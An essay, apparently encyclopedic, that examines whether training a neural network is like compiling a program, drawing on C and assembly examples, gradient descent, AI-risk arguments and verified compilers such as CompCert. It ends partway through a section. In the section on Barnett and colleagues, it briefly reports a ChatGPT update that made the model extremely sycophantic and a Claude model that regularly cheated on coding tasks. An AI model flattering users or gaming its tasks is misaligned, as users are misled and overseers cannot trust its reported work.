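# The compiler analogy: whether training translates a specification into weights

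## How a program is compiled and how a network is trained

The compiler analogy compares training a neural network to compiling a program. A programmer writes text, and a program called a compiler turns it into the machine code that a processor runs. In training, a developer collects data and picks a goal, and a training procedure turns these into a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers. Some people argue that the makers of such a system do not really control it because nobody writes those numbers by hand. Proponents of the analogy reply that almost nobody writes machine code by hand either, and people do not usually conclude that ordinary software is out of its makers' control. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made the comparison well known in his 2017 essay "Software 2.0". Critics answer that a compiler preserves the meaning of what it translates,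 whereas training only fits examples.

### From source text to binary

Take a function that returns the larger of two digits. Each input is a digit from 0 to 9, so there are 10 × 10 = 100 possible inputs, few enough for a person to check every one. In the programming language C the whole function takes one line:

`int larger(int a, int b) { return a > b ? a : b; }`

The part after "return" tells the function to give back a if a is greater than b, and b otherwise. This line is a source program, the text a programmer writes in a language whose rules determine what the program does on every input they cover. Under the rules of C, the function gives back 7 for 7 and 4. For 5 and 5 the condition is false, so it gives back b, which is also 5. The function also accepts much larger numbers, since `int` on an ordinary machine allows whole numbers up to about two billion, but the 100 pairs of digits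 are enough to work with.

A processor cannot run this text. A compiler translates a source program into another language, usually machine code. That machine code is called the binary, and few people read it. In everyday use, "compiling" often means the whole process of turning text into a file that runs. The manual for GCC, a widely used free compiler, divides this process into preprocessing, compilation, assembly and linking. Preprocessing pulls in any other files the text refers to. Compilation in the narrow sense turns the C code into assembly language, a readable notation for machine instructions, and assembly turns that notation into bytes. Linking joins those bytes to the rest of the program in a single file that the operating system can load.

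In the compilation step, the compiler splits the line into its smallest units (`a`, `>`, `b`, `?` and so on), builds a tree that records which units belong together, and checks that the types match. It then rewrites the tree in an intermediate representation, a stripped-down language between the programmer's and the processor's. LLVM, another widely used family of compilers, includes this function in its automated tests. In LLVM's *2004-03-30-Select-Max.ll* (2004), the intermediate form has three operations: compare A with B, select A if the comparison is true and B otherwise, and return the selection. The test fails if the machine code contains any of the common conditional jumps, which are instructions that send the processor to a different place in the program depending on some condition. Such jumps can slow a modern processor down, and this function does not need one.

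*Branchless max()* (2020) shows what LLVM makes of the same C expression for x86 processors, the kind found in many personal computers:

```
mov    eax, esi
cmp    edi, esi
cmovg  eax, edi
```

The names `eax`, `edi` and `esi` stand for registers, small storage slots inside the processor. When the function starts, a is in `edi` and b is in `esi`, and the rest of the program will read the answer from `eax`. The `mov` instruction copies b into `eax`. The `cmp` instruction compares a with b and records the result. The `cmovg` instruction, a conditional move, copies a into `eax` only if a was greater. A return instruction then ends the function. With inputs 7 and 4, `eax` holds 4 after the first instruction and 7 after the third. With 3 and 8, it holds 8 after the first instruction, and the conditional move does nothing. The conditional move takes effect for 45 of the 100 digit pairs. *Minimum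 implementations* traces the registers in the same way for a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, for which GCC produced the same combination of a compare, a move and a conditional move.

The assembler turns the larger-of-two-digits function into eight bytes, `89 F0 39 F7 0F 4F C7 C3`. The last byte, `C3`, is the return, and the three before it are a conditional move. An instruction listing hosted on SourceForge includes both, though it shows the move with its two registers swapped, as `0F 4F F8`. Hardly anyone who writes C ever looks at the machine code.

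The programmer doesn't choose the instructions either. *Branchless max()* also tries a handwritten version that replaces the condition with arithmetic on a − b. It compiles to seven instructions where the plain version needs three (leaving out the return in both cases), and it gives wrong answers when a − b is too large for the integer type. *Branchless max()* advises against writing such code. The compiler can also turn different source texts into the same instructions. Godbolt (2025), in *You can't fool the optimiser*, presented four odd routines for adding two numbers, one of them recursive, and the compiler reduced each to a single add instruction because the intermediate representation brings all four to a common form. The binary must still do only what the source program allows, a property called semantic preservation.

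### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is also a program, but it consists almost entirely of arithmetic. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a number, adds up the products, adds another number called a bias, and usually passes the sum through a simple fixed function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The multipliers and biases are the network's weights, which training adjusts. Training does not change the network's architecture, which is the number of neurons, the connections between them, and the fixed function each one applies.

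People write the network's architecture. *Compiling ML models to C for fun* (2023) describes micrograd, a tiny teaching library by Karpathy. One short line of Python sets up a network with two inputs, a layer of four neurons and one output neuron, with 17 weights in total. The library starts the multipliers at random values between −1 and 1 and the biases at zero, so the output is meaningless at first.

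The larger-of-two-digits function fits in an even smaller network. One neuron computes ReLU(a − b), another computes ReLU(b), and the output neuron adds the two results. For 7 and 4 this gives 3 + 4 = 7, and for 3 and 8 it gives 0 + 8 = 8. The network has nine weights: multipliers of 1 and −1 in the first neuron, 0 and 1 in the second, and 1 and 1 in the output neuron, plus three biases of zero. If the second neuron computes ReLU(a) instead, and the output neuron subtracts ReLU(a − b) from it, the result is the smaller digit. This changes three of the nine weights and leaves the architecture the same. A person can work out nine weights by hand, but large language models have billions, and training is the only known practical way to find them.

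Training needs examples of inputs with wanted outputs, such as "7 and 4 give 7", and a loss, which is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the wanted ones. A simple loss is the squared error, which is the square of the difference between the output and the wanted value. To lower the loss, gradient descent repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that reduces it. It finds that direction from the gradient, which gives the slope of the loss for each weight, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly.

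A network with a single weight w shows one step in full. Let its output be wx, and let the only example have x = 2 and a target of 6. If w starts at 1, the output is 2 and the loss is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the loss with respect to w is

2 × (wx − 6) × x = 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16.

The slope is negative, so raising w lowers the loss. Gradient descent multiplies the slope by a step size, also called the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight. With a step size of 0.05, the new weight is 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8. The output is now 3.6 and the loss is (3.6 − 6)² = 5.76.

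A second step uses the new slope, −9.6, to move w to 2.28, where the loss is about 2.07. Each step in this example cuts the remaining error to 60% of its previous value, so w approaches 3 and the loss approaches zero. The step size matters, because with 0.3 instead of 0.05, the first step would move w past 3 to 5.8 and raise the loss to 31.36.

With many weights, the update rule stays the same, but the slopes are harder to compute. The standard method, backpropagation, applies the chain rule from calculus one operation at a time, working backwards from the loss. In the example above, the slope of the loss with respect to the output is 2 × (2 − 6) = −8. The output is w times x, so the slope with respect to w is −8 times x, which is −16, as before. In a deep network, backpropagation repeats this calculation through every layer and finds the slope for each weight in one pass.

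*Compiling ML models to C for fun* sketches the complete training loop for a network that recognises handwritten digits. The network takes the 784 pixels of a small image, passes them through a layer of 50 neurons and ends in 10 outputs, one per digit, for a total of 39,760 weights. For each of 60,000 images, the loop runs the network, computes the loss, uses backpropagation to find the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and subtracts a small multiple of that slope from the weight. It goes through the whole set of images many times. Developers usually average the slopes over a batch of examples before each update, but otherwise the same loop trains much larger systems.

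### How a language model gets its weights

Language models start with pretraining, which applies this loop to a huge collection of text split into tokens. Anthropic describes tokens as short chunks such as common words, parts of longer words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the objective as a sum, over every position in the text, of the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that followed. The negative of this sum is a loss. A position adds about 1.39 to the loss if the network gave the right token a probability of 0.25, and about 0.69 if it gave 0.5. Pretraining alone does not make a model follow instructions, so developers next apply the same kind of loss to chosen pairs of an instruction and a good response, a stage called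 supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model produces its own answers and receives a score, called the reward, for each. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce prepared answers, while reinforcement learning gives it feedback on its own. The reward often comes from a second network, called a reward model, which developers train on outputs that people have ranked, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes. An algorithm then adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

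Anthropic's published account of two of its 2026 models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, follows this outline. Anthropic says it trained them on public web text, other public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. After pretraining, the models went through "substantial post-training and fine-tuning", which aimed to make their behaviour match a written document, Claude's constitution. Paid workers make some of the judgements about which response is better. Anthropic also has Claude models use the constitution to rank possible responses and to write training conversations.

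### Two other things called compiling

The compiler analogy compares the data and the goal to the source program, the training procedure to the compiler, and the finished weights to the binary. People in AI also use "compile" for two other things, neither of which translates training data.

A neural network can be compiled in the ordinary sense. PyTorch and TensorFlow, two widely used toolkits for building neural networks, include compilers that turn a network's code into fast instructions for a particular chip. *Compiling ML models to C for fun* builds a small version of such a compiler. Micrograd in standard Python took about a second to run one image through the digit network, which is too slow for processing 60,000 images many times, so the post translates the network's arithmetic into C. The source program is the network's list of multiplications and additions, and the compiled version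 should give the same outputs faster. The compiler works just as well on an untrained network with random weights, and developers use such compilers to speed up training itself.

The compiler analogy is also applied to the use of language models to write software. Since a model can turn a request in English into working code, some programmers wonder whether English is now the source language and the model its compiler. *I still care about the code* (2025), from a series by technologists at the consultancy Thoughtworks, rejects the idea because a compiler takes structured input and gives repeatable, predictable output, and a language model does neither. A programmer at exe.dev, which provides virtual machines, also calls it a category error, but on the grounds that a model is better than a compiler, because it can help with every level of a project from strategy down to machine code. The programmer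 had several AI agents build a server for looking up domain names from one initial design, and compared the results. The agents had made many important decisions without asking, and their decisions differed. For instance, their servers recovered in quite different ways when the database rolled back to an earlier state. In this use of the analogy, the source is a prompt and the output is program code. Training ended before anyone typed the prompt, and the model's weights stay fixed while it writes.

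## The argument that nobody writes a compiled binary by hand either

### "Grown, not crafted"

The compiler analogy answers the claim that AI systems are grown rather than built. The best-known version of that claim is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit focused on the dangers of advanced AI. In the second chapter, "Grown, Not Crafted", they write that engineers "failed at crafting AI, but eventually succeeded in growing it", a passage reproduced in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*. Computers became powerful enough for gradient descent to produce capable systems without anyone having to understand what formed inside them. People who build these systems describe them the same way. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has repeated his co-founder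 Chris Olah's remark that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Amodei compares training to growing a plant or a bacterial colony, where people set the conditions but cannot predict the exact structure.

Yudkowsky and Soares grant that AI researchers write ordinary, readable code. In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, part of their book's online supplement, they argue that this code is only the machinery that adjusts the numbers, and that experts who claim to understand AI usually mean that they understand this machinery. In Mounk's interview *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, Soares contrasted AI with ordinary software, using the year 2000 bug as an example. Programmers had stored years as two digits, which in effect told computers to treat 2000 as 1900, and they fixed the problem by changing that instruction. When a chatbot threatens a reporter, Soares said,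 its makers have no such line to change, because "The AI is the tuned numbers." Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reports that the book compares AI developers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will translate into behaviour.

Yudkowsky and Soares infer from this that engineers have far less ability to shape what an AI does. An engineer who wants an AI to have a new ability gets whatever mostly working solution the optimizer happened to find, and the book's case for catastrophe builds on that.

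Their inference starts from a lack of understanding. A cruder version starts from the fact that nobody wrote the weights. The compiler analogy directly answers the cruder version, and it also has some force against theirs. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* contrasts neural networks with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, whose engineers, it claims, could have explained every number in the program. That is plausible for the numbers the engineers put in themselves, but much less plausible for compiled machine code. A programmer who writes a one-line function to return the larger of two digits never chooses the conditional move that ends up in the binary. Programmers understand a binary through its source, so the dispute depends on whether a network has anything that serves the same purpose.

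### Karpathy's "Software 2.0"

Karpathy wrote *Software 2.0* (2017) to persuade programmers that neural networks were a new way of making software, when many people treated them as one more tool for machine learning. The essay hardly discusses control. In what he calls Software 1.0, a person writes every line, which picks out a single point in the space of possible programs. In Software 2.0, a person states a goal, such as matching a set of examples or winning at Go, and writes a rough skeleton that narrows the space. A search of the narrowed space then finds a program that works.

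In Karpathy's analogy, the source code consists of the dataset, which defines the wanted behaviour, and the network's architecture, which is the skeleton. Training "compiles the dataset into the binary", which is the finished network. He describes weights as a language unfriendly to humans, in which nobody writes because there are too many weights. Programming therefore becomes work on data. Some of the team label, clean and extend the dataset, while a few conventional programmers maintain the training code. If the network fails on a rare kind of case, the team adds labelled examples of it, where a conventional programmer would write new code. This corresponds to editing the source and recompiling, and is the part of the essay most relevant to control.

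Karpathy's examples of the change include image recognition, speech, translation, Go and databases. In the database example, a neural network replaced a standard index structure and ran up to 70% faster with about a tenth of the memory. He lists the advantages of the new kind of program. A network consists mostly of two operations, matrix multiplication and thresholding at zero, so engineers can build it into a chip or move it to another machine fairly easily. Each run takes the same amount of arithmetic and memory, which all but rules out infinite loops and memory leaks. A developer can remove half of a network's channels and retrain it to get a program that runs twice as fast but works a bit worse. Developers can also join two separately trained networks and train them further as one. The advantage Karpathy ranks highest is that networks beat handwritten code at many valuable tasks, at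 that time mainly those involving images, video, sound and speech.

Several of these advantages are guarantees of a kind about how the network runs. Karpathy argues that correctness is easier to guarantee because people only have to write a few basic routines, such as matrix multiplication. Correct routines ensure that the computer does the arithmetic that the weights specify, but not that this arithmetic labels a photograph correctly.

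Karpathy acknowledges that it is "very hard to tell how" a large trained network works, and that in many fields people will have to choose between a model they understand that is 90% accurate and one they don't understand that is 99% accurate. Networks can fail in embarrassing and unintuitive ways. They can also fail silently, for instance by picking up biases from millions of training examples that are very hard to examine. Karpathy also mentions adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often very slightly, to make a network go wrong. The silent failures are the most awkward for the analogy, because if the dataset is source code, nobody has read all of it, and it can contain instructions that nobody meant to give.

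The essay also describes training as both compiling and searching, which are not quite consistent. Compiling translates a program that someone already has, whereas searching means looking for any program that scores well on a test. Karpathy later leaned towards the search description when he distinguished tasks that people can specify from tasks whose results they can verify.

### "A compiler whose source is data"

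*Reading Made-Up Minds*, a 2026 essay, calls learning "a compiler whose source is data" and applies the analogy to the complaint that weights are unreadable. It traces the complaint from Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who pressed a version of it in the 1988 edition of their book *Perceptrons*, to Yudkowsky's phrase "giant inscrutable matrices". The essay replies that a binary looks just as meaningless in a hex editor, a tool for viewing raw bytes, and nobody concludes from this that people can only grow ordinary software and never write it.

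The essay then makes the large concession that this source "never existed as text at all". It calls the difference between the two cases "historical rather than mathematical", on the grounds that people know a compiled program had a source because they wrote it. That seems to understate the difference. Programmers who think a binary is behaving wrongly can check the source to work out what it should have done. If they have only a set of examples, they can look up the right answer for those examples, but often there is no definite answer for anything else.

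The author also grants that nobody can write weights by hand and that nothing suggests anyone ever will. In the author's view, the complaint goes wrong when it infers that people can't understand the weights because they can't write them. Much of the essay is about researchers reading parts of the learned program back out of a network. The essay defends the idea that networks are intelligible, but it does not argue that developers can determine beforehand what a network will do.

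### The argument in numbered premises

Neither essay spells out an argument about control. Put in full, it would run like this:

1. Nobody writes a binary by hand and hardly anyone reads one, yet people govern it. They can settle its behaviour in advance, check it and correct it.
2. They can do so because the binary derives from things people wrote, by a process people understand.
3. A neural network also derives from things people chose, by a process people understand.
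4. So a network is not ungoverned merely because nobody wrote its weights.

The premise about networks (3) has good support. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. They argue that such a network is far easier to understand through the code that makes it than through its finished properties. Their main subject is the brain, and they want neuroscientists to pay more attention to learning and development. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all of this, because their complaint is that the experts understand only the code.

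But "a process people understand" means different things in the two premises that use it. Someone who knows C and understands how its compiler works can read the source and tell what the binary will do with 3 and 8. Understanding gradient descent lets a person explain every update to every weight, but they usually still have to run the trained network to find out what it does with a new input. Petricek (2020), in *Is deep learning a new kind of programming*, makes the related point that if part of an ordinary program is obscure, somebody should know, or have once known, why it is there, whereas explaining a single weight in a deep network would require going back through the entire learning process.

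The argument relies on an unstated premise that what people wrote determines what the artifact does. This is true of a one-line C function that returns the larger of two digits, because the code determines the answer for all 100 pairs. Now suppose a developer trains a network to do the same job, but the training examples include only the 55 pairs in which the first digit is at least as large as the second. A network that always returns the first digit fits those examples perfectly. Given 3 and 8, it returns 3, which is not what the developer wanted, though nothing in the training data rules it out.

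People's choices settle the result of training in the sense that the same data, code and random starting weights would produce the same network again, at least on hardware that repeats its arithmetic exactly. A defender could point to this, but it is too weak a sense to support the analogy. Consider a short program that fills a file with bytes from a random number generator that always starts from the same seed. A person wrote the program, each step is easy to follow, and the file comes out identical every time. But if a computer then ran the file as machine code, nobody would think that the programmer governed what happened next. Training is much better directed than this, since it pushes the network towards wanted outputs. The example only shows that an understood process and a human starting point are not enough by themselves for people to govern the result.

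None of this undermines the stated conclusion (4), which follows from the premise about binaries alone. If binaries are governed and nobody writes them by hand, then something need not be written by hand to be governed. This weak conclusion is enough to answer the cruder objection. A stronger conclusion, that people govern networks as well as they govern binaries, requires the hidden premise to hold for networks too, and the fact that nobody writes machine code by hand doesn't show that it does.

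### A case for the stronger conclusion

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), by three founders of the AI company Mechanize, comes closest to defending the hidden premise, though it doesn't mention compilers. It concludes that "You do get what you train for", rejecting the opposite claim in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and it attacks the comparison between training and evolution on which they rely. The three founders argue that natural selection can act only on the genome, which contains nothing of what an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent has "granular control over all parameters in a neural network". They think this makes the link between training data and behaviour much closer and more predictable, and they compare it to upbringing. A person raised where everyone regards lending at interest as immoral will very probably come to think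 so too.

The point about evolution is a good one, but training could be far more predictable than natural selection and still far less predictable than compilation. The control is granular in that gradient descent sets every weight, but it doesn't follow that the people who run it have decided every output.

Their evidence from practice is stronger. Barnett and colleagues argue that language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it over successive versions. Such checking and correcting is a large part of governing something, but it shows less about settling behaviour in advance, since the developers learned of many problems only after release. Yudkowsky and Soares cite an update that made ChatGPT extremely sycophantic and a Claude model that regularly cheated on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues reply that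 such behaviour is rare and recognisably human, so it is no sign of alien motives. They may well be right, but this makes little difference to the comparison with compilers, because either way the developers got something they had not asked for.

### Whether AI is software

Part of this disagreement is over the word "software". David Manheim's *AI Is Not Software* (2024) described software as instructions that people write, and that fail only in ways "entirely determined by the human's instructions". Manheim argued that a generative model is a huge set of numbers that nobody chose or even looked at, with no specification of what it should do. He saw something like a source program in the training data and algorithm. But he wrote that when developers want a finished model to behave differently, they leave those alone and either train it further or change the prompts, which in the analogy means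 patching the binary. The contrast with Karpathy's programmers, who edit the dataset, slightly overstates the difference, since further training also involves choosing examples and running gradient descent. But further training starts from the existing weights, so whatever the earlier data put there may survive.

People disagree about what counts as the source code for a trained model, a disagreement that doesn't arise with C programs. Karpathy counts the dataset and the architecture, *Reading Made-Up Minds* counts only the data, and Manheim counts the data and the training algorithm, even though the training algorithm is the compiler in the usual version of the analogy.

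Several readers objected that Manheim's notion of software was too narrow. The commenter titotal replied that a neural network still runs as code, line by line, and gives the same output for the same input and random seed. Its output may be unpredictable, but so is that of a weather forecasting package. By Manheim's standard, the chess program Stockfish would be software and AlphaZero, which uses a neural network, would not, although to a user both produce good moves. Another reader pointed out that Stockfish has included a neural network since version 12. This weakens the example but somewhat supports the objection, because people kept using Stockfish as the same sort of thing as before.

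Guy Raveh argued instead that ordinary software lacks the virtues Manheim attributed to it. Its results depend on the machine and on who else is using it, there are often too many cases to test, and a programmer's idea of what a program does is only "a (perhaps very) educated guess". If Raveh is right, the premise that people govern binaries (1) is true only to a degree. Networks could then match binaries more easily, but the match would be less reassuring.

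Mikhail Samin's version won the most agreement in the thread. Samin argued that people design the algorithms in ordinary software, but a blind optimization process finds the algorithms in a neural network. The result is like "assembly code we don't understand sent to us by aliens", running on processors that people do understand. Raveh preferred this to the original post, and Manheim also agreed with it. Samin's comparison still treats the weights as a kind of machine code, but it removes the source code. That probably removes too much, because developers choose the data, the goal and the architecture, and can train again if they dislike the result, while nobody on Earth has any say in what the aliens send.

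In a follow-up, *Technologies and Terminology*, Manheim conceded that he had misstated his case. He agreed with a reader that AI is software in roughly the way a human being is chemistry, which is true but seldom a useful way to think about people. He now argued that deep learning needs new concepts, much as programming needed concepts beyond those of electronics, and he suggested the name "deepware".

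Petricek had earlier suggested comparing what people do with each kind of program, which avoids having to settle the name. Running a trained network is much like running a handwritten program, but building one, understanding one and proving things about one are quite different. titotal's best points concern running and Manheim's concern the other activities, so both can be right. Governing a program depends mostly on the activities where the two kinds differ.

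"Grown" has problems too. In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, Sean Trott expresses mixed feelings about the metaphor, though he has used it himself. He likes that it includes human choices, since a gardener chooses the soil, the planting depth and the amount of water without controlling the growth itself. But the metaphor doesn't specify what people fail to understand. Trott points out that they understand the training objective, the procedure and, for models whose developers publish them, the value of every weight. They can't explain why a model picks up abilities that nobody explicitly trained, or how its weights produce them. Trott imagines engineers who tune a machine of cogs and levers to emit particular exhaust fumes, then are surprised to find that it has also learned to drive. They can't work out which cogs steer it from knowing what they tuned it for.

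## What a compiler preserves

The argument that people govern binaries they never read depends on the unstated premise that what people wrote determines what the binary does. For compiled programs, semantic preservation supports this premise, and computer scientists can define that property exactly and in some cases prove it.

### Observable behaviour and the word "every"

The definition compares the behaviour of two programs. In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009), Leroy says that a program can finish, run forever, or "go wrong", which means that it attempts an operation with no defined result, such as reading past the end of an array. A behaviour includes which of these happens and everything the program reads and writes, in order. Suppose a small program reads two digits, calls the larger-of-two-digits function and prints the answer. One of its behaviours is to read 7,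 read 4, print 7 and finish. What happens in the registers along the way isn't part of the behaviour. Running time and memory use aren't either, according to the manual of CompCert, the C compiler that Leroy's paper describes.

Leroy writes S ⇓ B if the source program S can run with observable behaviour B, and C ⇓ B for the compiled program C. Semantic preservation is then the following property:

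If S cannot go wrong, then for every behaviour B, C ⇓ B implies S ⇓ B.

The compiled program does only what the source allows. Leroy's definition also requires that the compiled program cannot go wrong, which follows from this. But the source may allow behavior that the binary never shows. The C language doesn't fix the order in which a program evaluates the two sides of an addition. If `f` prints F and `g` prints G, a program that computes `f() + g()` may print FG or GF, and the compiler can pick FG. A compiler may also delete a division whose result the program never uses, so a source program that would have gone wrong by dividing by zero becomes a binary that runs normally. Lopes and Regehr therefore use the term "refinement" instead of "equivalence" in *Alive2 Part 1*.

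This property holds for every source program the compiler accepts, including those nobody has written yet, and for every run of each program on every input. The compiler may reject a program with an error message. Leroy points out that a compiler that rejected every program would meet the definition but be useless. The definition also doesn't require the output to be machine code, and a few compilers produce neural network weights.

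An optimization of the larger-of-two-digits function shows what the property permits. A compiler might first translate the function using a conditional jump:

```
      mov    eax, esi
      cmp    edi, esi
      jle    done
      mov    eax, edi
done: ret
```

As before, a starts in `edi` and b in `esi`. The `jle` instruction skips the second copy, `mov eax, edi`, if a is less than or equal to b. An optimizer can replace the jump and the second copy with one conditional move, `cmovg eax, edi`, which gives the three-instruction version that LLVM produces. Both versions return b for the 55 digit pairs in which a is not greater than b, and a for the other 45, so the optimization changes the instructions and may change the speed without changing any of the 100 answers.

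But the function accepts any two 32-bit integers, so there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible pairs. Testing a billion of them per second would take almost 600 years. A proof needs only two cases. If a > b, both versions return a, and otherwise both return b.

Tests on digits alone would miss a bad optimization. Suppose the optimizer replaced the comparison with a subtraction and returned b whenever a − b was negative. This gives the right answer for all 100 digit pairs. But if a is 2,000,000,000 and b is −2,000,000,000, the true difference is too large for 32 bits and wraps around to −294,967,296, so the code returns b. The C source is well defined for this pair and returns a, so the replacement breaks semantic preservation unless the compiler can establish that the rest of the program only passes digits to the function.

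### Proving a whole compiler correct

Researchers have proved compilers correct since 1967, when John McCarthy and James Painter published a proof for one that handled only arithmetic expressions. CompCert was the first realistic compiler for a language in wide industrial use to be proved correct. Leroy's team wrote most of it in Coq (now called Rocq), a proof assistant (a program that helps people construct mathematical proofs and checks every step).

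The 2009 version translated a large subset of C into assembly language for PowerPC processors, which are popular in aircraft. It used 14 passes and eight intermediate languages. The first passes simplified loops and spelled out operations that depend on the types of variables. The next pass chose processor instructions. The compiler then turned the program into a graph of simple instructions that used an unlimited supply of imaginary registers, and optimized it in that form. Later passes assigned real registers, arranged the instructions in a single sequence, planned each function's use of memory, and produced the PowerPC instructions.

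Every language in the chain has a formal semantics, a set of mathematical rules that determine which state a running program moves to next. This lets the team define precisely what it means for a pass to preserve behaviour, and prove separately that each pass does so. Together, the proofs show that the final program does only what the original source allows, because each pass's output does only what its input allows.

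The main method of proof is simulation. For each pass, the team defines a relation between the states of the original program and those of the program the pass produces. They prove that the two programs start in related states, and that whenever the original takes a step, the new program can take steps with the same input and output and reach a related state again. The two programs therefore stay matched however long they run. This reasoning goes from the source to the compiled program, the opposite direction from the definition. Leroy shows that the direction makes no difference when both languages are deterministic, because each program then has exactly one behaviour in a given environment.

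Leroy explains the pass that assigns real registers. A processor has few of them, so several imaginary registers often have to share one. Two can share if the program never needs both values at once. The compiler works out which values the program still needs at each point, and builds a graph that links every pair of imaginary registers that can't share. It then "colours" the graph by giving linked registers different locations.

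Because imaginary registers can share a real location, the proof requires a register to match its location only while the program may still read its value. Just before the comparison in the larger-of-two-digits function, the program will still read a and b, so their locations must hold the right numbers. The comparison then has the same result in both programs, both continue at the same next instruction, and the relation still holds. The team proves a step like this for each of the language's roughly ten kinds of instruction. Every program in the language consists of these instructions, so a finite proof can cover infinitely many programs.

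Leroy's team found the colouring routine hard to prove correct directly, so they proved a small checker correct instead. The checker inspects each colouring and aborts the compilation if linked registers share a location.

CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq. Of those lines, 14% define the compiler's algorithms and 76% are proof. On Leroy's small set of benchmarks, programs compiled with CompCert ran 7% slower on average than those compiled with GCC at its first level of optimization. Language models have since begun to write such proofs, which a proof assistant checks in the same way as proofs written by people. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), a model produced about 6,000 lines of proof for one pass of another verified compiler, CertiCoq. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents working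 in parallel ported CompCert to Lean, a different proof assistant, in six weeks.

### Checking one compilation at a time

Translation validation checks a single run of a compiler and leaves the compiler unproved. A validator compares the program before and after translation, and accepts the result only if it can establish that the translated program refines the original. No method can decide this for every pair of programs, so a validator has to reject some correct translations. Leroy shows that an unproved compiler with a proved validator gives as strong a guarantee as a proved compiler, since the validator rejects every wrong translation.

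Alive2, a tool by Lopes, Regehr and others, does this for LLVM's optimizations. It turns the two versions of a function into logical constraints and uses a solver to search for an input on which the new version does something the old one does not allow. The solver should find no such input for the two correct versions of the larger-of-two-digits function, but it should find a pair like the one with two billion for the version with the subtraction.

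*LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the limits of Alive2, which can run out of time on complex functions, handles only one integer size at a time, and checks loops only up to a fixed number of repetitions. In the paper's own tool, a language model proposes either a proof or a counterexample and Lean checks it, so the model, like CompCert's colouring routine, doesn't have to be trusted. In a test on 148 optimizations, the tool confirmed all 74 valid ones and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones.

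A binary can have such a guarantee even if it was made without a trusted compiler. In *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens*, Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou (2026) had AI agents prove that each of 35 real programs for the Ethereum blockchain does only what a readable description of it allows. The proofs don't depend on where the code came from, so the method would work equally well for code found by search, provided the search ended in such a proof.

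Framatome, which builds control systems for nuclear power plants, uses both approaches in the software that shuts down reactors. According to Berard and Kreckel (2026), in *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform*, engineers draw a diagram of connected blocks, and a generator produces C code from it. A separate checker, which must not share any code with the generator, confirms that the C code contains exactly the blocks and connections in the diagram and that each block runs after the blocks that feed it. The diagram doesn't specify the order of unconnected blocks, so many C programs would be correct, and the checker accepts any of them. CompCert compiles the C code only after it passes this check.

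### What random testing found

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and other compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the resulting binaries and compared the outputs. If one binary's output differed from the rest, its compiler was probably at fault. This works only if each program has a single correct output. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, for which it places no requirements on the compiler, and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose between several options. Most of Csmith's complexity comes from avoiding programs whose output depends on any of these.

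Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. Of the 281 bugs in GCC and LLVM, 95 led to wrong code. The other 186 made the compiler crash, so the programmer at least knows that something is wrong. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs their highest priority.

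One of the miscompiled functions was about as simple as the larger-of-two-digits function. It stored 1 in a signed byte and 255 in an unsigned byte, and returned whether the first was greater than the second. Under the rules of C, it should return 0, meaning false. The version of GCC that came with one release of Ubuntu Linux compiled it to return 1 at every optimization level.

Csmith found six bugs in CompCert that silently produced wrong code, all in the front end, which had no proof at the time. Two other bugs came from the formal description of PowerPC assembly language, which didn't limit the size of a number that has to fit in 16 bits. CompCert could therefore produce an instruction containing −44,432, which the assembler rejected. Six years of processor time turned up no wrong code in the proved optimization passes, where the other compilers had many of their bugs. This is strong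 evidence that the proofs made a practical difference. Leroy's team responded to the front-end bugs partly by extending the proof to more of the compiler.

CompCert has had wrong-code bugs since then. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, list several, mostly in the unproved code that prints the final assembly text or expands special operations into instructions. A mistake in the code for copying blocks of memory produced wrong binaries on four types of processor without any warning. They also found errors in the formal description of which registers certain operations overwrite. Those errors seem to have done no harm, but a developer could have proved a new optimization correct against the mistaken description and still had a compiler that produced wrong code. According to an estimate in CompCert's current manual, proofs cover about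 90% of the compiler's algorithms.

### If most compilers have bugs

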